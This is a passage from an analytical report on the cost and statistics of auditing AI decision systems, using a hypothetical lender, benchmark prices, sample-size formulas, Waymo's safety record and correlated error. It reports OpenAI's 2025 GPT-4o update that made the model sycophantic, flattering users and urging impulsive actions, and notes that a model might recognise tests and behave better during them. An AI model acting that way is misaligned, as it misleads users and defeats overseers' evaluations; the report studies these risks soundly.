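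Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an April article that promotes the EvalEval Coalition's format for sharing test results, collects prices from this project and others. Testing one agent on GAIA, a set of questions requiring web searches and reasoning, cost as much as $2,829. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. Most of that pays for the agent's use of the model, and $1,320 pays for a second AI system to grade the work. A more powerful grader would have cost about $830 a paper, or $16,600 in all, roughly twice the cost of the work being graded.

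Running these tests on newer models still isn't cheap. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives June 2026 prices for running three leading models through five benchmarks. One pass costs between $64 and $2,270, or about $0.74 to $12.50 per task.

The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it retries, can affect the cost of an evaluation as much as the model does. According to Hugging Face, a project called Exgentic spent $22,000 testing different agent configurations and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the least expensive on identical tasks. Kapoor and colleagues compared two combinations of model and scaffold on the same web tasks. One cost $171 and was slightly more accurate than the other, which cost $1,577.

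These capability benchmarks measure whether an agent can repair software or find a fact online, so they would not show a lender how its model treats seasonal workers. The lender can still use their prices to estimate the computing part of its bill. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median of $0.44 per task for a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline customers, which is probably the closest of the nine to office casework. At that price, running an agent on 2,000 past loan applications would cost $880.

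Determining the right answers costs far more. Benchmark tasks come with an answer or an automatic test, so grading them is usually cheap, but someone has to decide what the lender should have done with each application. At $40 a file, rereading 2,000 files costs $80,000, so most of the assumed $100,000 would pay for people's time.

Later versions cost less to test because the lender can reuse the same answers. If the first evaluation of the year costs $100,000 and each of the other three costs $20,000, the annual bill falls from $400,000 to $160,000. The lender can't reuse the answers forever, because the mix of applicants changes and developers who keep adjusting a model to the same 2,000 files will eventually have one that does well on those files but not necessarily on new ones. If the lender also wanted to know whether refused applicants would have repaid, it would need an experiment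 like Monedo's, and the losses could easily exceed every other item in the evaluation.

Published prices leave out some of the spending on evaluation. Shi and colleagues point out that a team may run a benchmark dozens of times while developing one version. In June, running a standard coding benchmark on one leading model cost $715, so thirty runs would cost about $21,000 before the team had a version to release. Mistakes also add to the cost. Kapoor and colleagues paid to test a customer-service agent, then had to discard the results because they discovered that the agent's instructions contained examples from the benchmark.

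### Paying for repeats

Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination once. Hugging Face estimates that it would cost about $320,000 to run the $40,000 set eight times to get statistically credible results. Eight runs of PaperBench would cost more than $75,000 for a single agent.

A single run can greatly overstate how reliable an AI system is. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task. The rate would have stayed at 60% if the agent had solved the same tasks every time, and would have fallen below 2% if each attempt had independently had a 60% chance of success. The agent was evidently dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. At the lender, this would mean that some applicants' results depended on which run they happened to get.

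Only part of an evaluation has to be repeated, because the right answer to an application doesn't change between runs. The formula is too crude here because it multiplies the lender's whole evaluation by eight, which would raise its cost from $0.40 to $3.20 per decision and make the model cost more than the people. Seven more runs of 2,000 applications, at $0.44 per application, would add about $6,000 per version, so a lender whose model gives variable answers has little excuse for testing it only once. Repeats cost far more when an expert has to grade new material from every run, such as a written explanation to the applicant.

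### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

The cost of running a model through an evaluation also depends on the number of test cases. Researchers have greatly shortened static tests, in which a model answers a fixed list of questions. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of such tests, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. According to Hugging Face, other researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced a 14,000-question test to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

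Such large cuts are possible because most of the questions are redundant. Some don't help to tell the models apart because every model gets them right or every model gets them wrong. Many of the others separate the same strong models from the same weak ones.

With agents, the same approach reduces costs by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. Ndzomga suggests keeping the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. In a standard statistical model of testing, the information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the agent solves it. This product is 0.25 for a task that half of agents solve but only 0.09 for one that 90% solve. Across seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44–70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking of agents.

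Agent benchmarks start with dozens or hundreds of tasks rather than thousands, so fewer can be removed. Each remaining task still requires a full run of many steps. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, so a subset of tasks that worked well for earlier agents may work less well for one with a new scaffold.

Shi and colleagues shorten the runs instead. In one of their examples, an agent made the correct one-line repair at step 23 and then took 22 more steps to test it. They trained a small program on more than 21,000 past runs to predict whether an agent would succeed, and stopped each new run once confidence in the prediction was high enough. This saved 13–26% of the steps, and the predictions were right 89–97% of the time. Stopping early changed the agents' measured success rates by an average of one or two percentage points.

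These methods suit someone who wants to know which agent is best, but the lender mainly needs to know how often its model is wrong. Ndzomga says his method is inappropriate when people need absolute claims about performance. An error of one or two points would be at least as large as the difference between the model's 4% and the underwriters' 5%. A lender that kept only the moderately difficult cases would also lose the ordinary applications that every earlier version got right, so it wouldn't notice if a new version started getting them wrong. It could sensibly use a short test to choose between candidate versions, then pay for a full evaluation of the one it wanted to release.

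Computing costs may fall on their own. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. He also expects thorough tests of the newest capabilities to cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, because the latest models do better the more money is spent on running them. Falling prices would therefore benefit a lender that is content with last year's performance, but might not benefit one that always moves to the newest model.

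Cheap models could also change the cost of live review. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI system looked for flaws in benchmark tasks at an average cost of about $0.60 per task. If reviewing a loan file cost the same, the lender could have all one million decisions reread for $600,000, compared with $400,000 for people to read 1% of them. The price is only a rough guide because checking a test question differs from checking a loan decision. The lender would also have to evaluate the reviewing system and pay people to look at the decisions it flagged.

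### What organisations pay for audits

Prices for real audits range from under $2,000 to several million dollars a year, mainly because the word covers such different amounts of work.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. The auditor has to examine whether the tool may disadvantage people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). AI Audits USA, which sells compliance services, says prices for a single tool start at $1,500–$2,000, though it says most firms quote privately. SOMA, another seller, advertises an audit for $9,000 within 21 days. These are asking prices, so they are weak evidence of what employers pay. For an employer with 10,000 applicants a year, $9,000 is $0.90 per applicant. An audit this narrow can be cheap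 because the auditor only compares selection rates between groups and doesn't have to establish who deserved the job.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The rules for these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A conformity assessment, which checks a system against the Act's requirements, has no settled price yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports delays in naming the bodies that will carry out assessments and a lack of agreed technical standards. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine piece that argues the Act is backfiring, cites the German AI Association's estimate of €300,000 a year in operating costs, including more than €200,000 for certification. Industry groups have an interest in high estimates.

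Part of the disagreement about EU costs is over what to count. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that one analyst included quality management systems in his estimate of the Act's cost. These are the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard, and they can cost hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. European Commission staff called including them misleading, saying most companies that make AI systems already had them. Both could be right about different companies, since a bank with a compliance department would pay only for the additions, while a start-up might have to pay for everything.

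Banks have validated their models for years, but the cost of a single validation is hard to establish. RMA, an association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders in 2024, and 69% named cost as a main obstacle to doing more validation. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. If a validator costs $200,000 a year, the lender's assumed $100,000 would pay for six months of one person's work, which seems reasonable for an important model.

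The survey also suggests that four evaluations a year is a lot for a conventional model. Half of the banks validated their highest-risk models every two years, and only a quarter did so as often as once a year, though most also carried out a lighter annual review. If the lender spent $100,000 every two years to evaluate a stable scorecard, the evaluation would cost $0.05 per decision instead of $0.40. Assuming four versions a year makes more sense for a system built on a language model, since both the lender and its supplier may change it often.

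The most expensive audits examine the developers of the most capable AI systems. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for these audits and give rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain. The lowest level costs about $300,000–$600,000, and auditors spend weeks or a few months testing a system but largely take the company's word for how it operates. The next costs $1 million or more, because auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and check that the system they tested is the one in use. The top two levels require continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, though the highest isn't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce these costs, but think that greater risks may justify spending the savings on more testing.

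They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change so often. Frequent changes increase the number of versions in the formula. A $500,000 audit costs the lender $0.50 per decision if it stays valid for a year. If the lender needs a new audit every quarter, the cost rises to $2.00 per decision, the same as quality review of the underwriters.

### Where the saving disappears

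With four evaluations a year at $100,000 each and the review rates assumed earlier, checking the model costs the same as checking the underwriters at 250,000 decisions a year. Below that, the model costs more to check. The threshold would fall to about 60,000 decisions if each review cost $167, or to about 31,000 if the lender instead had a stable scorecard that it evaluated every two years.

A lender with 10,000 applications a year, enough work for ten underwriters, is far below the first threshold. It spends $20,000 a year on quality review. A model would save it money only if evaluations cost less than $16,000 a year, or $4,000 per version, which might pay for a narrow bias audit but not for rereading 2,000 files. Yet OCC's *Bulletin 2025-26* (2025), from the US regulator of national banks, says that even small, less complex banks had been validating their models in full every year because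 people thought its guidance required this. The bulletin tells them to match the work to their risks instead.

Small lenders could also share the cost. Suppose 100 of them, each with 10,000 applications, use the same model, and its supplier passes on the $400,000 cost of evaluations. Each lender pays $4,000, or $0.40 per decision. If each also spends $10,000 a year on testing its own thresholds and data, that adds $1.00 per decision, and live review brings the total to $1.80. This is only $0.20 less than the $2.00 for people, and a second local test in the same year would eliminate the saving.

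Large lenders can lose the saving by changing the model too often. A lender making a million decisions a year breaks even at 16 full evaluations, or four versions of the model for each of four loan products. If it updated the model monthly for two products and fully evaluated each update, evaluation would cost $2.80 per decision. In practice, it would probably run a shorter test after changes it considered minor and accept the risk of misjudging one.

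Live review also limits the saving. If a model makes a million decisions and is evaluated four times, the saving disappears once reviewers read 4% of its decisions. If a law required them to read half, as one does for Social Security's disability approvals, review alone would cost $20 per decision.

If the model only advises the underwriters, the lender saves nothing on checking. The lender still pays $2.00 per decision to review the underwriters' work, plus $0.40 to evaluate the model. The model might still be worth having if it made the underwriters faster or more accurate.

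## How far does a passed audit predict later decisions?

Most of the lender's $100,000 evaluation budget pays people to reread about 2,000 past applications. The lender wants to use those files to predict how the model will treat the next million applicants. It can use statistics to estimate how far to trust the prediction if the model, the applicants and the economy all stay the same. If one of them changes, the result may no longer apply, however many files the reviewers read.

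### How many files the lender has to reread

If reviewers pick files at random, the number they need is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the error rate they expect, *d* is the margin they can accept, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 1,825. Halving the margin takes four times as many files, or 7,300. The total number of decisions barely matters, so 1,825 files serve a lender with 10 million applications about as well as one with 100,000.

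The lender needs one such sample for each version of its model. To know each of its 1,000 underwriters equally well, it would have to reread 1.8 million files, more than the 1 million they decide in a year. If it only cared about last year's files, and not about how each underwriter tends to decide, it would still need about 650 files per underwriter, or 650,000 in total.

This comparison overstates the model's advantage because it assumes that each underwriter is audited separately. One sample of about 1,825 files is enough to estimate the workforce's average error rate, so using a model saves money on finding out where errors come from but not on measuring how common they are.

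The lender's quality review checks 50 files per underwriter, which, like the Board of Veterans' Appeals' sample, is too few to judge individuals. An underwriter with a 5% error rate would make two or three errors in 50 files on average, but about one in ten such underwriters would make five or more by chance. If all 1,000 underwriters had that error rate, a manager who sent everyone with five or more errors on a course would pick about 100 people who needed it no more than their colleagues. Among underwriters with a 10% error rate, about one in nine would make two errors or fewer and look better than average.

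Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, explains the same problem on its safety data page with an invented school district where 30% of students fail an exam. If ten students in a class of 20 fail, the class looks much worse than the district, but the difference could easily be chance. Comparing the class with a whole state instead hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the class having only 20 students.

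### Groups and rare failures

An average can hide a group that the model treats badly. The lender would need 36,500 files to get the same precision for each of 20 groups, such as seasonal workers, pensioners and the self-employed. At $40 each, those files would cost more than the $1.2 million a year that the model saves on checking.

The lender would also have to select the files by group. Seasonal workers are one applicant in fifty, so a random sample of 1,825 files would contain only about 36 of them. Reviewers would quickly notice that the invented model refused them all. If it were wrong about 10% of them instead, the sample would contain only three or four errors, too few to tell a pattern from chance.

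Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the model treats all 20 groups equally well and the auditor tests each at 95% confidence, there is about a 64% chance that at least one group will look unusual. The auditor can check that result by drawing a fresh sample from the group, which takes more work but is better than concluding from the first result that the model is unfair.

Checking how an individual underwriter treats a particular group is even harder. Each underwriter sees only about 20 seasonal workers a year, too few to measure their treatment to within a percentage point. An auditor testing a model can invent as many applications from seasonal workers as the test requires.

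Some failures are so rare that an audit may miss them. Suppose the model occasionally reads a yearly income as a monthly one and approves a loan twelve times too large. If this happens with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

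By this rule, even after 1,825 clean files, there could still be about 1,600 of these oversized loans a year. To show there are fewer than ten a year, the lender would need 300,000 clean tests. That is feasible for this failure because a simple program can compare each loan with the applicant's income, so nobody has to read the files. A refusal for a bad reason is harder to spot automatically.

### Driverless cars

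*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies these calculations to driverless cars. US road traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

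Even a safer fleet would probably cause some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it would have to drive to show that its death rate was 20% lower than human drivers'. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

The lender's model is also 20% better than its underwriters, with an error rate of 4% instead of 5%. By the same formula, the lender needs about 2,500 files to show this if it already knows the underwriters' rate. (If it has to estimate both rates, it needs about 5,300 files from each side.) Those 2,500 files would contain about 100 errors, which is about the number of deaths needed in the fleet calculation. A fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to cause that many deaths because they are so much rarer than lending errors.

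Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them, at least in terms of deaths and injuries. Ten years later, by the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). These reductions are much larger than 20%, so they became clear much sooner than the figure of 11 billion miles might suggest.

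The figures come from Waymo, but it has to report its crashes to the federal government, and it publishes enough data for others to repeat the analysis. An independent study also found that the cars crashed less often, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

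Waymo collected this evidence by monitoring its cars on public roads after it had removed the drivers, so the record doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock's point about testing before release. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately. It also pools many software versions, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, so the 82% doesn't describe any particular version. The benefit varies by type of crash. Injury-causing vehicle collisions at intersections fell by 96%, but front-to-rear ones fell by only 48%.

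The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven relatively little. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" there. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets the same day.

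Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that the cars didn't hit anything. A count of crashes would therefore not have revealed the problem, even if it had included freeways. The cars kept running on city streets, and these incidents don't contradict their record there. But Waymo was also selling rides on freeways without strong evidence about how the cars drove on them.

The fault had also come up before, in similar incidents on 18 May. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective steps. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California that year. A single system is easier to repair, but someone still has to test whether the repair worked.

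In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's RAND analysis ignores everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so the researcher thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. The researcher still finds the simple calculations useful because they show that some safety claims lack enough evidence even in the best possible case, where nothing ever changes.

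### When applicants or the economy change

A model's error rate can rise even though the model stays the same. Suppose the lender's model is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in five is self-employed, its overall error rate is 4%. If the lender then advertises to small businesses and the self-employed share doubles to 40%, the overall error rate rises to 6%.

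The change affects the underwriters too, but perhaps less. If they are wrong about 4.5% of salaried applicants and 7% of the self-employed, their overall error rate rises from 5% to 5.5%. The model was better than the underwriters when the auditor tested it and is now worse, although neither has become worse at judging either kind of applicant. A lender that had asked for separate error rates could have predicted this with simple arithmetic, but the overall 4% was not enough to do so.

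A recession is harder to allow for, because someone with the same job, income and debts as last year's borrower may now be much more likely to default. Separate error rates from last year don't help, since they may all be out of date. The lender may not find out for months, because borrowers have to miss several payments before a loan counts as bad.

### Updates, and the withdrawal of a ChatGPT model

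When the lender updates a conventional model, it can build on the earlier audit by running both versions on the same 100,000 past applications and comparing the answers automatically. If the versions disagree about 500 applications, or 0.5%, their error rates on that set can't differ by more than half a percentage point, because when they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Reviewers need to read only those 500. Testing an underwriter this way before and after a training course would mean paying for every file to be read twice.

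This shortcut works for yes-or-no decisions. But when a model writes free text, nearly every answer differs a little between versions, and someone has to know which differences matter. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT.

The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that it flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main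 reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before releasing the model. It tested the model on sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users but also covered subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given different versions. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results and user reactions more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

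OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

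OpenAI ran these evaluations itself, but an outside auditor using the same tests would presumably have passed the model too. A larger sample would only have measured the same things more precisely. The A/B test was also weak because one of its measures was the share of thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model partly to earn. A lender would make the same mistake if it trained a model to copy its underwriters' decisions and then scored it by how often the underwriters agreed with it.

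The staff who talked to the model came closest to finding the fault, although they had no measurements to support their judgment. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behavior problems of this kind even when the A/B results look good, and that it will add tests for sycophancy. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle, and it concluded afterward that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A lender that fully evaluates major versions but only spot-checks minor ones could therefore miss a similar fault.

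The episode also supports one part of the case for a single model. OpenAI withdrew the faulty version everywhere within about five days of starting the release, faster than any employer could retrain a large workforce.

### Different instructions, thresholds and users

OpenAI softened the model's behavior by changing only its instructions. New instructions can also make a model stricter. If the lender's auditor tests a language model with one set of instructions and a manager later adds "be cautious with irregular income", the audit no longer covers how the model treats seasonal workers.

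Changing a threshold can have a similar effect. Suppose an employer uses a model to choose applicants for interview, and 60% of men and 50% of women score above the threshold. The women's rate is 83% of the men's, which passes the four-fifths test, a rough check for discrimination in US employment practice. The employer then gets more applications and raises the threshold until only 30% of men pass. If the women's scores are distributed like the men's but slightly lower, about 22% of women will pass. That is 73% of the men's rate, so the model now fails the test even though it gives the same scores as before.

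When a lender lowers its approval threshold, the extra applicants it approves are people it used to refuse, so it has no repayment records for anyone like them.

Sometimes the auditor never examined the model that makes the decisions. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* describes an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. The auditor read the documentation for one assessment and interviewed people, but didn't test any models, and acknowledged that the audit wasn't representative of HireVue's models. Researchers who audited another seller, Pymetrics, examined seven models, some picked at random from those built for recent clients. Brookings recommends random selection, and wants sellers to keep deployed versions so that auditors can test them later.

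Users can also make the final decisions less accurate than the audited model's by overruling it. Suppose the lender keeps its underwriters and lets them overrule a model that is wrong in 4% of cases. If they overrule it in 2% of all cases, the final error rate could be from 2%, if every change is right, to 6%, if every change is wrong. The underwriters improve on the model only if more than half of their changes are right.

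If underwriters overrule the model in 10% of cases, they can't improve on it. Even if they caught all 40,000 of its errors, they would also reverse 60,000 correct decisions, for an error rate of 6%, compared with 4% for the model alone and the underwriters' original 5%. The overrides may also favor some applicants, for instance if underwriters make exceptions for people who phone to complain. An audit that compared only the model's recommendations between groups wouldn't detect this.

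An audit would also overstate how well a model behaves in use if the model could recognise the test and behaved better during it. Monitoring the model in use is a safeguard against this, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

### Do assessments of people have the same problems?

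A new driver can get a licence after a short drive with an examiner, without first driving 275 million miles. The test can be short because we already know a lot about people who pass it. Insurers have records of millions of earlier drivers, and someone who can stop for a red light can usually also recognise a closed road. An examiner can't assume that a new AI system's abilities go together in the same way. Waymo's cars did far better than people at intersections but drove into a construction zone. A new version of a familiar system falls between these two cases because its predecessors' records provide some evidence about it.

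Most of the other problems affect people too. A recession makes both a model's training data and an underwriter's experience out of date. An underwriter may hear that a local factory is closing and adjust before any defaults appear, but all 1,000 are unlikely to do so, or to adjust by the right amount. A new manual changes underwriters' decisions much as new instructions change a model's, except that some people will misread the manual or ignore it.

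People also change without announcement, as they learn, get tired or leave. An assessment of one underwriter is no use once that underwriter has gone, but the error rate of the whole workforce is more stable. If a fifth of the underwriters leave in a year, their replacements would have to be wrong 10% of the time to raise the overall error rate from 5% to 6%. An update can raise a model's error rate by that much overnight. An old audit may be a better guide to a large workforce than to a model that has changed since, as long as nothing has affected all the underwriters at once.

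Auditors can choose the wrong measure for people at least as easily as for a model. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reported accuracy above 90% for years because it counted errors leniently, and sampling more decisions would not have corrected that.

People know when they are being tested, so an underwriter will probably take more care in an exam, or with a team leader watching, than on a busy Friday afternoon. Employers can get around this by reviewing a random sample of ordinary files after the decisions are made. The lender can do the same with its model. A sample of live decisions also includes the current applicants, instructions and thresholds, and any changes the underwriters made, so it avoids several problems of testing before release. But the review happens only after those applicants have received their decisions.

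## How does correlated error change the risk?

The hypothetical lender's underwriters make about 50,000 errors in an average year. How much that number varies from year to year depends mainly on correlated error, meaning mistakes that tend to occur together.

### The spread around the average

If a year has *n* decisions and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*. Correlation doesn't change this, because the expected total is always the sum of the individual probabilities. A thousand underwriters who all learned from one bad manual make as many errors on average as a thousand who trained separately and have the same error rate.

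Correlation does change how far the total strays from its average. The usual measure is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical deviation. A single decision has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of these, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of decisions. If any two decisions have a correlation of *r*, each covariance is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), and there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. So:

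variance of total errors = *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If some pairs are more closely correlated than others, *r* is the average over all pairs.

For the invented lender's underwriters, *np*(1 − *p*) is 47,500. If their errors are independent, *r* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 218, so they make between 49,500 and 50,500 errors nearly every year. If *r* is 0.01, the bracket is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is about 21,800, a hundred times larger. The same underwriters could then easily make 30,000 errors one year and 70,000 the next.

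A reviewer reading files would not notice a correlation of 0.01, because finding one wrong decision raises the chance that another is also wrong only from 5% to just under 6%. The correlation still has a large effect on the total because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs.

When underwriters' errors are independent, one underwriter's unlucky month offsets another's lucky month in the lender's total, but this does not help the applicants they wrongly refused.

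A fault that never changes doesn't add to the spread either. The model that refuses every seasonal worker makes about 20,000 errors that way every year. The spread comes from faults that the lender can't predict. A hidden fault like this is a risk while the lender is choosing a model, but once the lender knows about the fault, it can add the errors to the average.

### The effective number of decision-makers

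Another way to express the correlation is to ask how many independent decision-makers would give the same spread. The average of *n* independent results has a variance of *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one result. With correlation, it is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. The two match when the number of independent decision-makers is:

effective number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. In the table, *r* is the correlation between two underwriters' yearly error totals.

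| Correlation | Effective number, 10 underwriters | Effective number, 1,000 underwriters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If underwriters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, hiring 990 more underwriters adds almost no independent judgment. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, make the same point about AI systems that check other AI systems, which at that correlation never provide more than the equivalent of two independent opinions, however many are used. Real panels of AI judges also lose much of their effective size to correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that one panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

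The correlation has to be between the same units that *n* counts. The earlier figure of 0.01 was for pairs of individual decisions. Yearly totals are usually much more closely correlated, because luck mostly averages out over an underwriter's 1,000 files, leaving what the underwriters have in common. If every pair of decisions had a correlation of 0.01, whether or not the same person made both, the underwriters' yearly totals would have a correlation of about 0.91. The combined error rate of all 1,000 underwriters would then be barely steadier than that of one underwriter.

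*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models each evaluator's error as noise, which is new at every judgment, plus bias, which persists and which evaluators may share. Suppose twelve people with similar training judge the same candidate, and their biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their scores cuts the noise to 0.29 of one person's, so the panel becomes more confident. But averaging reduces the bias only about as much as it would for 1.1 people with independent biases, so the panel doesn't become much fairer.

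### A fault that lasts all year

The lender's model was supposed to make 40,000 errors a year. Suppose it does so in most years, but each year there is a 2% chance of a common fault, a single defect that makes many decisions wrong at once. In a year with the fault, 40% of its decisions are wrong. Its average is then:

0.98 × 40,000 + 0.02 × 400,000 = 47,200 errors a year

This is still better than the underwriters' 50,000. But in one year out of fifty, on average, the lender makes 400,000 errors, eight times as many as the underwriters make in a typical year.

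If the yearly chance of the fault is *f*, the model and the underwriters make the same number of errors on average when 40,000 + 360,000*f* = 50,000, which gives an *f* of about 2.8%. This break-even chance would be about 6.3% if the fault made 20% of decisions wrong, and about 1% if it made all of them wrong.

A lender can't learn from its own experience whether its yearly chance of a fault is above or below the break-even point of 2.8%. If the true chance is 2%, the probability of seeing no fault in ten years is 82%. By the rule of three, the lender would need more than a century without a fault to be 95% confident that the chance was below the break-even point. Records from a hundred other lenders would help, but not if they all used the same model, because the records would all reflect the same fault.

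The fault gives the model's decisions a correlation of about 0.056 and its yearly error total a standard deviation of about 50,400. These figures are correct, but they don't describe any actual year, because the lender gets either about 40,000 errors or about 400,000.

The same correlation can therefore be consistent with very different risks. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from reliability engineering for the extreme case, in which a shared cause makes every decision wrong at once. If this happens with probability *g*, and decisions are otherwise wrong independently with probability *q*, then the correlation is *r* = *g*(1 − *q*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the overall error rate. For the underwriters, a correlation of 0.01 could mean that their yearly error rate is typically a couple of percentage points above or below 5%. It could also mean that they have a one-in-1,900 chance each year of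 getting every decision wrong, with almost constant error totals in other years. Ten ordinary years of records would show the yearly variation in the first case but not the risk of total failure in the second.

### When the spread matters

If each wrong decision does the same harm regardless of how many others occur, the lender should care only about the average number of wrong decisions, so it should choose the model based on the figures above.

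The answer can change if harm grows faster than the number of errors. A lender loses some profit if it wrongly approves a few thousand loans, but it may go bankrupt if it wrongly approves a few hundred thousand. If harm is proportional to the square of the number of errors, average harm is proportional to the square of the average number of errors plus the variance. On average, the model would then do almost twice as much harm as independent underwriters, even though it makes fewer errors.

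*Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for farms that each follow one model. Using different models on different farms can reduce losses that depend on the farms' combined mistakes, though it doesn't correct any one farm's mistake. For example, a river could be badly harmed if every farm in a valley used too much fertilizer at once, even if one farm doing so might cause little harm.

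The spread also matters when an organisation can correct only so many errors. If everyone with a wrong decision complained and the lender's staff could reopen 60,000 files a year, they could correct all the underwriters' 50,000 errors, provided those errors were independent. They could also correct the model's 40,000 errors in a normal year, but a faulty year would leave 340,000 people waiting. Staff could reopen only 20,000 of those files in each later year, so the backlog would take 17 years to clear. The lender could avoid most of this delay by repairing the model and rerunning the files, if it still had the money to lend and the applicants still wanted the loans.

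For an applicant, having a second chance may matter most. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 5% of creditworthy applicants independently, only about one creditworthy applicant in 3.2 million is refused by all five. If all five use the same model, one in twenty is. If two lenders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, an applicant wrongly refused by one has a 52.5% chance of being wrongly refused by the other. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes the point that someone who seems to get several tries may have something closer to one.

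### Two firms and a better algorithm

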